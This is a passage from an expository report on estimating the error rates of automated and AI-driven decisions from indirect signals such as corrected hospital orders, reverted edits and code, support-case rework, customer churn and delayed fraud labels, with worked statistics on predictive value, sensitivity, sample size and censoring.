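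The size of a correction can also help show whether it fixed an error. Spector and colleagues point out that changing an insulin order from 29 units to 30 may only reflect what the pharmacy has available, whereas changing 3 units to 30 probably fixes an error. They also exclude cases where a doctor replaces one 40 mg order with two of 20 mg, because the total dose is the same. An operator counting corrected refunds could similarly ignore rounding differences and refunds that staff split into two payments.

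### Corrections as the outcome of a trial

A signal that occurs thousands of times a year can show whether a change to the system reduces errors. Between December 2010 and June 2011, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age and had to click to confirm it. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before reaching the ordering screen. The third group had neither check.

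Across 901,776 ordering sessions, the odds ratio for a retract-and-reorder event, compared with no check, was 0.84 with the alert (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98) and 0.60 with re-entry (0.50 to 0.71). Because these events are rare, the odds ratio for re-entry means about 40% fewer of them.

The fall in actual errors may have been larger. Suppose that 76.2% of the events in the group with no check were errors, and that false alarms were equally common in every group. For every 100 events without a check, there would be 60 with re-entry, and about 24 in each group would be false alarms. Errors would then have fallen from about 76 to 36, a little over half. By the same calculation, the alert's 16% reduction in events would be a reduction of about 21% in errors.

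This calculation assumes that clinicians in each group later noticed the same share of their errors. A doctor who has just typed a patient's initials may feel sure she has the right record and not look again, so some of the apparent improvement may be errors that nobody caught. But to explain the whole result, the share noticed would have had to fall by about half, which seems unlikely.

The measure was also used to test US guidance that had recommended letting clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. A trial with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders found no detectable benefit compared with allowing four (odds ratio 1.03, 0.90 to 1.20). The two groups may not have worked very differently, however, because clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66% of their sessions, according to NQF's account of the trial. Neither trial would have been possible using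 voluntary reports, of which there were six a year.

### A high PPV with unknown sensitivity

The researchers interviewed only clinicians whose orders the search had flagged, so errors that nobody corrected could not affect the PPV of 76.2%. The measure's sensitivity was 100% if the 170 confirmed errors were the only ones, but 9% if there were another 1,700 that nobody corrected in time.

A member of the NQF committee that evaluated the measure raised the related objection that these errors are by definition the ones people caught, so their link to errors that reach patients is unclear. The measure's developers reply that both kinds have the same causes, citing a study of hospital records in which 247 injuries from drugs and 194 near misses had similar causes. This is a good argument for using the measure in trials, because removing a shared cause should reduce both kinds of error, but it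 does not show what fraction of errors people catch.

The errors people miss may also differ from the ones they catch. Garrod and colleagues report that nurses often realised an order was wrong because it did not fit the patient's condition. If two patients have pneumonia and a doctor orders an antibiotic for the wrong one, the order looks plausible and may go unquestioned.

In *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors*, Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how many errors reach the patient. Among 293,039 orders in 2019 for scans that use radiation, they found 148 retract-and-reorder events and 3 cases in which the wrong patient received radiation. They concluded that 2% of wrong-patient orders reached the patient and that staff intercepted the rest.

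These counts imply a sensitivity of 98% (148 of 151), but they come from different kinds of evidence. The 148 are all the events that the search flagged, and with a PPV of 76%, only about 113 would be errors. The 3 come from reports to a New York State system, which required somebody to realise that the wrong patient had been scanned and then report it. If hospitals reported only one such case in ten, there would have been 30, and about 21% of wrong-patient orders would have reached the patient. The study also leaves out errors that staff intercepted in other ways, such as a radiographer refusing to do the scan.

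Reviewing a random sample of orders would settle the question, but these errors are so rare that the sample would have to be large. Adelman and colleagues' 2009 figures imply about 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, so a sample of 10,000 would contain only about six of the kind the measure already detects.

An easier check is to compare two ways of finding the same error. *Detection and Remediation of Misidentification Errors in Radiology Examination Ordering* (Sheehan, Safdar and colleagues, 2020) did this for orders to scan the wrong side of the body, such as the left knee instead of the right. The study examined 76,468 imaging orders from one year at a veterans' hospital in Wisconsin. Its software, or *trigger*, flagged orders in which the side code contradicted the doctor's notes or no side appeared, and did not look for corrections. It flagged 440 orders, and reviewers confirmed 389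 as errors, a PPV of 88.4%. Staff had separately recorded 154 wrong-side errors while completing a safety checklist before scans.

| | Recorded by checklist | Not recorded by checklist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by trigger | 47 | 342 | 389 |
| Missed by trigger | 107 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 154 | Unknown | Unknown |

The trigger missed 107 of the 154 checklist errors, or 69%. In 89 of the missed errors, the side was wrong but the side code and the notes did not conflict, so the software had nothing to flag. The other 18 included misspellings, unusual text and confusing sets of cancelled orders.

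Sheehan and colleagues say they could not calculate sensitivity because that would have required checking a huge number of unflagged orders. The table allows two rough estimates. If the checklist errors were typical of all errors, the trigger's sensitivity was 47/154, or 31%. If the two methods together found every error, it was 389/496, or 78%. Any error that both methods missed would lower the second figure.

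The study also shows that people can avoid the consequences of an error without correcting the record. All the completed scans that the researchers reviewed were of the correct side, but staff had not corrected or documented 116 of the 389 errors (30%) as hospital policy required. Staff made the proper correction in 84% of cases where they only had to change a wrong side code, but in only 5 of the 19 cases where the doctor had to cancel the order and place a new one. Sheehan and colleagues suspect that staff simply scanned the correct side without correcting the order. A hospital that counted corrected orders would have missed these errors, and it would have missed a larger share of the errors that took more effort to correct.

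### Reverted edits and reverted code

Corrections of automated work have the same two weaknesses: people change correct results, and they leave wrong ones alone.

| Correction | Harmless reasons | Errors that nobody corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Reverted Wikipedia edit | Editors disagree about wording, or someone undoes their own test edit | A false date on a page that few people read |
| Reverted AI-written code | The team postpones a feature, or the change conflicts with another | A security flaw that no test covers |
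| Back-office repair of a support case | The customer changes her mind, or a manager grants a goodwill refund | Useless advice, which leaves no transaction to repair |

On Wikipedia, where people make most of the edits, an editor can *revert* a page to an earlier version. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, has developed separate models to predict whether other editors will revert an edit and whether volunteers would judge it damaging. Each page's history already records reverts, but to find out which edits are damaging, people have to read and label a sample of them.

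A common way to find reverts is to look for a version of a page that is identical to an earlier one. This method can count good edits as reverted and miss damaging ones. Suppose someone improves a page on Tuesday, a vandal damages it on Wednesday, and an editor restores Monday's version on Thursday. Tuesday's good edit then counts as reverted along with the vandalism. If the editor instead rewrites the damaged sentence, the page doesn't match any earlier version, so the vandalism doesn't count as reverted.

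On the English Wikipedia, a program called ClueBot NG removes suspected vandalism without a person checking first. If an editor later restores the removed text, the program may have been wrong, although vandals also restore their own edits. Some wrongful removals may never be reversed, because a newcomer may not know how to restore an honest edit and nobody else may look at a quiet page.

Software teams also keep a history of every change and can revert one that causes trouble. If an AI system's code goes into a product without a person reading it, a later revert is a possible sign of error. (Code that a developer reviewed first is not an automated resolution, and the reviewer may already have removed the worst mistakes.) But developers often repair a fault by adding new code rather than reverting the original change, so counting only reverts misses those repairs. Counting every later edit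 to the same lines would include many of them, but also ordinary edits that extend or tidy the program.

A more precise method takes changes that developers describe as bug fixes and traces each altered line back to the person or program that last wrote it. This works well when a fix replaces a faulty line. It can fail when the original mistake was an omission, such as a missing check on a payment amount, because a fix that only adds lines leaves no old line to trace.

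Even accurate tracing would not make revert rates for AI-written and human-written code directly comparable. A team may use AI mostly for prototypes it expects to discard, which would raise the AI's rate, or mostly for routine code that nobody looks at again, which would lower it. Testing also affects the rate, because a mistake that breaks an automatic test may lead to a revert within minutes, while an equally serious mistake in untested code can remain for years.

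### Back-office repair after a support case

AI support agents increasingly issue refunds and change orders themselves, so other departments may have to repair their mistakes. In CX Network's *The CX metric every AI-first service team needs*, Nixalkumar Patel, a product manager at LG Electronics, proposes measuring this with a *post-resolution rework rate*, the share of AI-resolved cases that later need corrective work because the resolution did not hold. The rate includes only cases whose observation window has ended. Patel's examples include a refund of the wrong amount and an address change that never reached the delivery system. Patel provides no data, so the rate's PPV and sensitivity are unknown.

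Patel's rate combines work by employees and operations teams with repeat contacts from customers. This is reasonable for measuring the total burden of failed resolutions, but an operator who wants to know what back-office repairs add would need to count them separately. A quick repair may also prevent a complaint, so repeat contacts can fall only because staff are fixing errors sooner.

Patel also recommends recording a reason for each repair. The hospital evidence suggests that those reasons need checking before anyone relies on them. In one of the studies that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, "wrong patient" was the true reason for only 48% of the orders that clinicians had voided under that label. In two later studies, which covered all types of reason, 70% and 80% of the stated reasons were accurate. Support workers may also record wrong reasons, for example by choosing the first one on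 the list when they are in a hurry.

Patel also suggests defining what the company's records should show when each type of request is handled successfully. For a refund, the correct amount should reach the payment system. An operator could check this for every case instead of waiting for an employee to notice a problem by chance. The check would find refunds that the AI promised but never issued, but not refunds that it wrongly refused, because a refusal is consistent with the absence of a payment. The imaging trigger similarly missed errors when an order gave the wrong side consistently.

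Back-office staff also tend to look hardest for errors that cost the company money. Suppose an AI agent issues 100 refunds that are too large and 100 that are too small, and the finance team finds and corrects 80 of the overpayments and 10 of the underpayments. The team has corrected 90 of the 200 errors, a sensitivity of 45%, but someone looking only at the corrections would conclude that the agent was eight times as likely to overpay as to underpay. Finding the other 90 underpayments would depend mostly on the customers, as it did with the short refund in the Alibaba experiment.

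## Churn and customers who leave without complaining

A customer who receives too small a refund may say nothing and shop elsewhere. *Churn*, the share of customers who leave in a given period, could reveal errors that produce no ticket, appeal or chargeback, but customers also leave for many other reasons.

Churn is easy to count when customers have a contract, because a subscriber has to cancel or let the subscription lapse. A shop without contracts has to infer from inactivity that a customer has left. Suppose it treats anyone who has bought nothing for 90 days as lost. A customer who buys at random about once a month will go that long without a purchase only about 5% of the time, so the gap is evidence that she has left. A customer who buys about once a year will do so 78% of the time, and the shop will usually be wrong to count her as lost. Statistical models reduce this problem by comparing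 the time since each customer's last purchase with how often that customer used to buy.

Many online services lose customers in both ways. Ascarza, Netzer and Hardie (2018), in *Some Customers Would Rather Leave Without Saying Goodbye*, studied a website that emails discount offers to its members, who can either unsubscribe or ignore the emails. Their model sorted members into three groups by behaviour:

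| Group | Opens an email | Clicks on an offer | Unsubscribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 52% | 23% | 0.1% |
| At risk of unsubscribing | 56% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Silently gone | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

More members left silently than unsubscribed, and few of the silent ones came back, so a company that counts only cancellations would miss most of these departures. Watching for a drop in activity would not necessarily identify members who were about to cancel, because they opened emails as often as engaged members did. Unsubscribing also does not always mean leaving, since people who had left the mailing list of a performing arts organisation in the same study could still buy tickets.

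### Complaining and leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman called complaining *voice* and leaving *exit*. Lowenstein (2025) illustrates the difference with a restaurant. A diner who complains that the hamburger is overcooked has identified the fault, but if the diner stops coming without saying anything, the owner can only guess why.

Customer departures are less informative than complaints, but they may reveal errors that complaints miss. Unhappy customers who have somewhere else to go can leave even when complaining doesn't seem worth the trouble.

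The *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, asked people why they had not complained about a problem with a financial product. Depending on the product, 40% to 60% thought nothing would happen, and 23% to 43% thought the problem was too trivial. Those who expected nothing to happen seem more likely to leave than those who thought the problem trivial, so churn might reveal some of the more serious errors that nobody reports. Their pessimism had some basis, since in 57% of attempts to complain, people found the process difficult or could not complete it.

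In the UK survey of purchases of all kinds, people took no action on 22% of the problems they noticed. Addario and colleagues found that younger people and those in financial difficulty were less likely to act, so complaints underrepresent their problems. Both surveys depend on people's memories, and neither can be used to estimate churn, because many people who don't complain remain customers.

Whether unhappy customers complain or leave depends on the market. Lowenstein summarises Hirschman's view that customers complain less when leaving is easy, although their complaints carry more weight when they could leave. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2021) tested part of this in *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, using 4 million tweets to or about US airlines. People tweeted more when service got worse (measured by punctuality in an earlier version of the paper, from 2017), and the increase was larger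 where the airline ran a large share of the flights. An airline comparing complaints between cities might therefore find more where passengers have few alternatives, even if its service was equally bad everywhere.

Some unhappy customers neither complain nor leave. *Extending the Hirschman Model* adds avoidance, grudge-holding and retaliation to the possible responses. For example, a bank customer might keep her account but stop using the automated support that gave her a wrong answer. This would not appear in churn or complaint data, and the support system might appear to have fewer problems.

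### Evidence that failures drive customers away

Several studies link poor service to lost business, but few measure the effect of an error on churn. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) comes fairly close by examining Uber riders who arrived much later than the app had estimated, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. Riders with the longest delays went on to spend 5% to 10% less on Uber than similar riders whose identical trips were on time.

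This was a matched comparison, not an experiment, and the paper gives few details of it. Whatever delayed a trip, such as a week of roadworks, might also have changed how much people travelled afterwards. A late arrival also isn't always an error, since the estimate may have been reasonable until an accident closed the road. A 5% fall in spending could mean that a few riders left or that many rode slightly less.

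The researchers, three of whom had worked at Uber, also ran a randomised experiment with 1.5 million riders who had just had a late trip. Some received an apology by email, some a $5 coupon, some both and some neither. Of the riders who received nothing, 67.4% took another trip within seven days, compared with 68.0% of those who received only a coupon. Because every rider had had a late trip, this difference measures the effect of the coupon rather than of the lateness. Detecting such a small change in retention requires a lot of data. With about 190,000 riders in each group, the difference of 0.6 percentage points had a standard error of about 0.15. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error would have been about 2 points, too large to detect the effect.

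An apology without a coupon may have done slight harm. Depending on the wording, riders who received only an apology took about 0.6% to 1.1% fewer trips over the next 84 days than those who received nothing. Two companies with the same error rate could therefore have different churn if they respond to errors differently.

Ascarza and colleagues found that an engaged member who had been receiving better offers than usual had a 15.2% chance of going silent by the next email, compared with 19.5% for one who had been receiving worse offers. However, the researchers did not randomise the offers, and sending a dull offer is not the same as making a wrong decision.

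The evidence on wrongly declined payments is weaker. *Payment Declines Hit Gen Z Harder Than Any Other Generation*, an article by the payments news and research company PYMNTS, reports that 47% of retailers think such declines have a very or extremely negative effect on customer retention. Another PYMNTS article, *43% of Retailers Say False Declines Are a Major Problem for Shoppers*, describes a survey of 300 executives at large online retailers for a related study with the payments company Nuvei. Executives can't easily tell whether a customer who disappeared after a decline would otherwise have stayed.

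Aite Group's *Combating False Declines Through Customer Engagement* (2017) surveyed 1,095 US consumers and found that people with higher incomes were more inclined to leave a bank that wrongly declined their payment. But people often say they would leave a bank and then stay. The FCA survey found that only 6% of people in the UK with a day-to-day bank account had switched provider in the previous three years.

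A shop could get much better evidence from the test in which it approves a random share of the payments that its fraud model would decline. The approved and declined groups should start with the same mix of genuine customers and thieves, so a difference in their later purchases would show the effect of declining payments. The comparison would be most reliable among established account holders, since a thief who gets away with one purchase may come back for more. A sample of 200 approvals can give a rough idea of how many declines are mistaken, but it would usually be far too small to measure a difference in later purchases.

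Experiments on automated support have mostly measured outcomes other than churn. Wang and colleagues counted repeat contacts over seven days, and *Generative AI in Action* (2026), another field experiment at Alibaba, reports how often customers tried again within ten minutes. Neither measure shows whether customers left for good. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) measured sales over two months in a randomised trial of 44,614 shoppers who had asked a question before buying. Some reached an AI agent, and the others got an automatic message that no customer service was available. A bot that gave many wrong answers could still lead to more sales than no service, so the trial cannot show how wrong answers affect loyalty.

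### How many customers a comparison needs

Suppose each customer has one automated resolution a month, 5% of resolutions are wrong, and 2% of customers leave each month. Suppose a wrong resolution adds 3 percentage points to a customer's chance of leaving that month. Then 1.85% of customers with a correct resolution leave, and 4.85% of those with a wrong one.

Of 100,000 customers, 2,000 leave. About 243 of those had a wrong resolution, so leaving has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12% for error, and about 93 of the 243 would have left anyway. A reviewer who examined the last resolution of every departed customer would find errors at more than twice the rate of a random check, but seven out of eight resolutions would be correct.

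If the error rate rises from 5% to 6%, churn barely moves:

0.0185 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0200

0.0185 + 0.03 × 0.06 = 0.0203

The increase is 0.03 percentage points, or 30 more departures per 100,000 customers. Chance alone typically shifts the monthly total of 2,000 by about 44 in either direction.

To find out how many customers it would take to detect the increase, suppose the company compares two groups, one with each error rate. A standard design has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its *power*) and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists (its *significance level*). If churn is c₁ in one group and c₂ in the other, the number of customers needed in each is approximately

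n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [c₁(1 − c₁) + c₂(1 − c₂)] / (c₂ − c₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Putting in 0.0200 and 0.0203 gives about 3.4 million customers per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a larger effect takes far fewer customers. Each row below starts with total churn of 2%.

| Change in error rate | Effect of a wrong resolution on churn | Change in total churn | Customers per group |
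|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | +3 points | +0.03 points | 3.4 million |
| 5% to 10% | +3 points | +0.15 points | 142,000 |
| 5% to 6% | +30 points | +0.30 points | 37,000 |

Churn can therefore reveal a large rise in the error rate at a large company, or a smaller rise if the errors, such as wrongly closed accounts, drive away many of the people they affect. It is a poor way to detect a slight drop in a support system's accuracy. Experts who checked resolutions directly could detect the rise from 5% to 6% with about 8,100 cases per group, assuming they judged each one correctly.

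These figures also depend on the groups differing only in their error rates. If a company compares this month with last month, a price rise or a competitor's offer could easily move churn by more than 0.03 points. Attempts to keep customers can also raise churn. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* describes a retention campaign after which more subscribers left, especially those whose usage was falling or highly variable. Randomly assigning customers to the old or new system removes most of these influences. But the new system may also be faster or ruder than the old one, so a difference in churn would still not measure errors alone.

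Testing whether errors make customers leave is much easier once experts have identified the errors. Detecting the difference between 4.85% and 1.85% churn takes only about 560 customers with a wrong resolution and 560 with a correct one. At an error rate of 5%, finding 560 errors would mean checking about 11,200 random resolutions. By then the company would know its error rate to within about 0.4 points and would not need churn to estimate it. The comparison would still help estimate how many customers leave because of errors, although it could overstate the effect, since difficult cases may both go wrong more often and involve customers who were already unhappy.

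### People who cannot leave and people who have no wish to

When people cannot readily leave, churn will stay close to zero however many errors a system makes. strategy+business' *Exit strategies* quotes Hirschman's observation that when exit is unavailable, voice is the only way dissatisfied people can react. The people whom Michigan wrongly accused of unemployment fraud could not take their claims to a rival agency. A hospital patient whose insurer refuses to cover a place in a nursing facility can hardly change insurers right away, and a household with only one water company cannot change at all.

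A benefits agency that wrongly ends someone's payments might mistake the result for a normal departure, because that person disappears from its list of claimants just like someone who has found a job.

Some customers can leave in principle but fail when they try. In the FCA survey, people could not complete 26% of their attempts to switch current accounts and 38% of their attempts to switch credit agreements. A provider could therefore reduce its churn by making it harder to leave, without correcting any errors.

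Other businesses lose so many customers for ordinary reasons that the effect of errors is even harder to see. In the same survey, 61% of people with motor insurance had switched provider within three years, about ten times the share for day-to-day bank accounts. Many were probably looking for a lower price, so an insurer's high churn may reflect its prices rather than its errors. The number of customers needed for a comparison also grows roughly in proportion to churn. If 4% of customers left each month instead of 2%, detecting the rise in errors from 5% to 6% would require about 6.7 million customers per group.

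Finally, customers have no reason to leave over an error they never notice, and an error in their favour may make them more likely to stay. A customer who receives a refund that the rules don't allow may come back because the shop was generous. If all of a system's errors had this effect, churn would fall as the error rate rose. If half of the errors add 3 points to churn and the other half, all in the customer's favour, reduce it by 1 point, the average effect is only 1 point, and the number of customers needed per group rises from 3.4 million to about 31 million.

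## Delayed signals and signals that never arrive in time

A customer may reopen a ticket within the hour, but a cardholder might dispute a payment months after the shop approved it. An operator who counts signals soon after a set of decisions will miss the ones that arrive later.

Suppose a shop closed 10,000 tickets last week and customers have reopened 120 of them so far. This count is *right-censored*, meaning that observation has ended before some signals that would still have come. To estimate the final number, the shop can use a *maturity curve*, F(t), which gives the share of all eventual signals that have arrived t days after the resolution. It draws the curve from older tickets that have had time to collect nearly all their reopenings. If 60% of eventual reopenings normally arrive by this point, the expected total is

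120 / 0.60 = 200

About 80 reopenings are still to come, so the final rate will be about 2% instead of 1.2%. Chance alone could easily put the estimate off by 18 reopenings in either direction. The shop could estimate sooner, but if only 10% of reopenings arrive on the first day, it would have about 20 to work from and the typical error would be about 45.

The estimate also goes wrong if a new system changes how quickly people return. Suppose a new AI agent started handling tickets last week. Customers will come back later than they used to if the agent suggests fixes that take several days to fail, and sooner if its bad answers are obviously bad.

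| Share of reopenings that have already arrived | Expected total | Final rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (customers return sooner) | 150 | 1.5% |
| 60% (as before) | 200 | 2.0% |
| 40% (customers return later) | 300 | 3.0% |

If the old system's rate was 2%, the shop cannot tell from the 120 reopenings whether the new agent is better or worse. It can check the estimate of 200 by waiting another week. If 80% of reopenings normally arrive by then, it should see about 40 more. A much smaller number would suggest that customers had returned early and the estimate was too high, and a much larger one the opposite.

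Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how long stolen cards stayed unblocked after the first fraud. Only 1% were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, and most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. An operator who counted the blocked cards after one day would have to multiply that count by more than three to estimate the total number of stolen cards.

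Their maturity curve includes only cards that somebody eventually blocked. Such a curve reaches 100% once every signal has arrived, even if most errors never produce one.

### Why a signal may be missing

A missing signal can have at least four causes besides a correct decision or an error that nobody would ever report:

- **The case is too recent.** The customer will write back tomorrow.
- **The window is too short.** The customer writes back on day nine, but the operator counts repeat contacts for only seven days.
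- **Another event came first.** The customer closes her account before she gets round to complaining. Statisticians call this a *competing event*.
- **The error itself affects what the operator can observe.** For example, customers with wrong answers may close their accounts more often than customers with correct ones.

Waiting solves only the first of these problems. An operator who cannot wait can use survival methods, which medical researchers developed for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. To estimate the chance that a customer reopens a ticket within 30 days, the shop calculates, for each day after closing, the share of still-closed tickets that were reopened that day. It uses every ticket that has reached that age, so last week's tickets contribute to the figures for the early days and older tickets to those for the later days. It then combines the daily shares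 into a 30-day estimate. The method assumes that last week's tickets will behave in their fourth week as older tickets did in theirs.

*Delayed-feedback models* apply the same idea to individual cases, which helps when an operator wants to train software on recent decisions. Instead of treating every quiet ticket as a success, the model estimates the chance that its signal is still to come. If p is the chance that a customer ever reopens a ticket, the chance for one that is still closed after t days is

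p·(1 − F(t)) / (1 − p·F(t))

With p = 0.02 and F(t) = 0.6, this gives 0.81%. Multiplying by the 9,880 tickets that are still closed gives 80, the same number as before. The advantage is that both p and F(t) can vary with the type of case.

Some operators use early events as provisional labels. *Mind the gap* describes this approach at Meta, where it can take weeks or months to learn that a customer will not pay. Labels based on events soon after the transaction are noisier, but they let the model train on more recent data. In a live test, the approach increased Meta's revenue by a statistically significant amount.

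None of these methods can recover signals from beyond the observation window without guessing the shape of the curve there, so the operator has to follow some cases for longer. A shop could track a sample of customers for 60 days and see what share of their repeat contacts came in the first seven. However, a longer window also includes more unrelated events, as happened with the cancelled hospital orders.

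### When customers leave before they complain

Competing events need more care because two reasonable calculations give different answers. Suppose 1,000 customers receive a wrong answer. Each week, of those who have neither complained nor left, 10% complain and 30% close their accounts. After four weeks, 218 customers (22%) have complained and 653 have left.

A basic survival calculation treats the people who left as if the shop had stopped observing them. It gives 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, as the share who would have written back if nobody could leave, assuming that those who left were as likely to complain as those who stayed. Competing-risks methods give the 22%, which is the right figure for predicting how many complaints will arrive.

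The 34% is not necessarily the better figure for comparing two systems whose customers leave at different rates. People who close an account over a wrong answer may well be the ones who think complaining is pointless, and if so, the assumption behind the 34% is false. The shop can't check this from its records, because nobody can observe what the customers who left would have done had they stayed.

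According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a performance estimate based on the labels that have arrived is biased if either the delay or the choice of which labels arrive depends on the model's decision or on the correct answer. Otherwise, the estimate is only out of date.

Card fraud often fails this condition. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a network with 10,000 attempted frauds a month. The network declines 4,000 of them and wrongly approves the other 6,000. Nobody reports 2,000 of those, and another 1,500 reports have not arrived when the network next trains its model. That leaves 2,500 frauds with labels, and about 200 of those labels are wrong. Correcting perfectly for delay would raise the number of labeled frauds from 2,500 to 4,000, or from 42% of the wrong approvals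 to 67%, but the other third would still be missing because nobody reports them.

Dhama, who works at Mastercard, also points out that delay varies between banks, countries and types of payment, so a single average curve can mislead. Suppose bank A reports 90% of its eventual frauds within a month and bank B reports 30%. If each has 50 frauds, 60 reports arrive, and dividing by the average of 60% gives the correct total of 100. If thieves then shift towards bank B, so that A has 20 frauds and B has 80, only 42 reports arrive and the same calculation gives 70. Fraud seems to have fallen by 30% when it has not changed. A separate curve for each bank would give the correct total, 18/0.9 + 24/0.3 = 100. Dhama warns that thieves who know where reports are slow could exploit the delay.

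Dhama's proposed correction gives more weight to kinds of fraud that are rarely observed in time. For this to work, every kind of payment must have some chance of being observed, and among reported payments with the same recorded details, the delay must not depend on whether the payment was really fraudulent. The second condition fails if, as seems likely, banks process clear-cut fraud faster than ambiguous cases. The early labels would then include too many easy cases, and the correction would not remove the bias.

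### Fast and slow fraud labels

Fraud teams find out whether some payments were fraudulent much sooner than others. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which software scores each authorised payment and investigators telephone the cardholders behind the riskiest ones, which quickly produces labels for those payments. Every other payment has no label until the cardholder disputes it, or until a set period, such as a month, passes without a dispute and the system assumes it was genuine.

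The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. Their larger dataset contained about 55 million European online payments over 296 days, or about 185,000 a day, so software alone decided nearly all of them.

Investigators quickly learn which alerts were false alarms, but they learn about missed frauds much later. Suppose they check 100 flagged cards in one day and find that thieves had used 40 of them. They know that day that 40% of the alerts were right. The system caught 80% of the stolen cards if thieves used 50 that day, but only 10% if they used 400. The operator won't know which until cardholders have had time to report the rest.

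Even the share of correct alerts is hard to interpret. In the larger dataset, it peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest. An increase may therefore mean only that there was more fraud.

Labels for fraud also tend to arrive before labels for genuine payments, as *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) points out. Suppose a shop took 10,000 payments last week, 20 of them were fraudulent, and cardholders have reported 12 of those so far. If the shop treats every unreported payment as genuine, it will calculate a fraud rate of 0.12% instead of the true 0.20%. If it uses only payments that already have a label, it will calculate a rate of 100%, because every label so far is a report of fraud.

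Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how best to train a model on these two sets of labels, assuming the slow ones arrived after seven days. The table gives results for the larger dataset. Precision is the share of alerted payments that were fraudulent, and AUC again measures how well the model ranks all payments.

| Labels used in training | Precision of alerts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 0.73 | 0.87 |
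| Slow labels only | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled in one model | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Both, in separate models whose scores are averaged | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Correct labels for every payment in the past week (impossible in practice) | 0.63 | 0.96 |

The model trained only on investigators' labels was good at picking out fraud among the riskiest payments but the worst at ranking payments in general, because its training data included few ordinary ones. The second and last rows show the effect of delay. Those two models trained on about the same number of days, but one model's labels were a week older, and its precision was six points lower.

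The researchers tried to make the investigated payments representative by giving less weight to the types that investigators were most likely to check. Precision fell from 0.73 to 0.68 in the larger dataset and from 0.73 to 0.59 in a smaller one. They used a different version of the learning method for this test, which may account for part of the fall. They argue that the payments most likely to be checked are also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the weights suppress the frauds. Weighting worked when they instead chose payments at random from those above €500.

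A low-scoring payment has practically no chance of being investigated unless the same card triggers an alert, so errors among low-scoring payments cannot be estimated by reweighting the investigated ones. Checking some low-scoring payments at random would solve this, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that investigators would ignore such requests, because each one would mean leaving a riskier payment unchecked.

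### Detecting a decline before the labels arrive

When labels take months to arrive, an operator wants an earlier sign that a model is getting worse. In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a second model to predict when a fraud model will be wrong. They tested it at Mastercard on two nine-month datasets, one of payments and one of card accounts. They trained the fraud model on the first two months and the second model on the fraud model's errors in the third, then followed both for the remaining six.

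The second model triggered an alarm in the fourth month of the test on both datasets. Standard methods, which look for shifts in the data or for low-confidence predictions, triggered one in the fifth or sixth month. The table compares the changes the second model estimated over the six months with the changes later calculated from the labels.

| | Payments: estimated | Payments: actual | Accounts: estimated | Accounts: actual |
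|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud detected, by value | −34% | −56% | −51% | −32% |
| False alarms | +170% | +201% | +144% | +173% |

The estimates for false alarms were fairly close. The estimates for detected fraud correctly showed a fall, but one overstated it by about 20 points and the other understated it by about the same amount. The printed formula for detected fraud also divides by the total value of actual fraud, which an operator would not yet know.

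Two features of the test make the early warning look better than it might be in practice. Both fraud models got much worse, so the test does not show how often the method would raise an alarm about a model that was still working. The second model also has to be trained on labels, and Sethi and colleagues put the usual delay in getting them at one to six months. With a six-month delay, the labels for the third month would not be complete until the ninth, which is the last month of the test and two months after the alarm.

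A method that learns from past errors may also miss new ones. Solozobov used the IEEE-CIS payments to test monitoring without labels. A simple fraud model learned from the first 30 days. Software then compared the next five 30-day periods with the first on 52 inputs, the model's fraud scores and its uncertainty. Solozobov made artificial changes to the data and counted a change as detected if a combined score fell clearly below its level in the unchanged data. The last column gives the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1.

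| Artificial change | Periods in which monitoring detected it | F1, first to last period |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0.18 to 0.14 |
| Random noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.18 to 0.12 |
| Noise added and some labels changed | 5 of 5 | 0.17 to 0.04 |
| Frauds relabelled as genuine, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.16 to 0.01 |

The monitoring caught changes in the inputs but missed a change in the link between inputs and fraud. It was certain to miss that change, because none of the monitors used labels and Solozobov had changed only the labels. The test therefore illustrates a logical limit and doesn't measure how often real changes go unnoticed. Relabelling frauds as genuine is also more like cardholders ceasing to report fraud than like thieves finding a new method, which might leave some trace in the inputs.

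In the first period, the noise triggered an alarm although the model's F1 score was as high as it had been on unchanged data. An alarm about the inputs therefore doesn't always mean more errors, and the model can fail almost completely without triggering one.

Solozobov also simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days in which no labels arrived, scoring from 0 to 1 how well the available evidence could support decisions about the model. After 60 days, the score was 0.42 if nothing else had changed and 0.24 if the link between inputs and fraud had changed. After 180 days, the scores were 0.04 and 0.01, respectively. These figures follow largely from formulas that Solozobov chose, including one in which the freshness of the evidence halves about every 35 days, so they do not measure how quickly real fraud models deteriorate.

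### Cancers found between screening rounds

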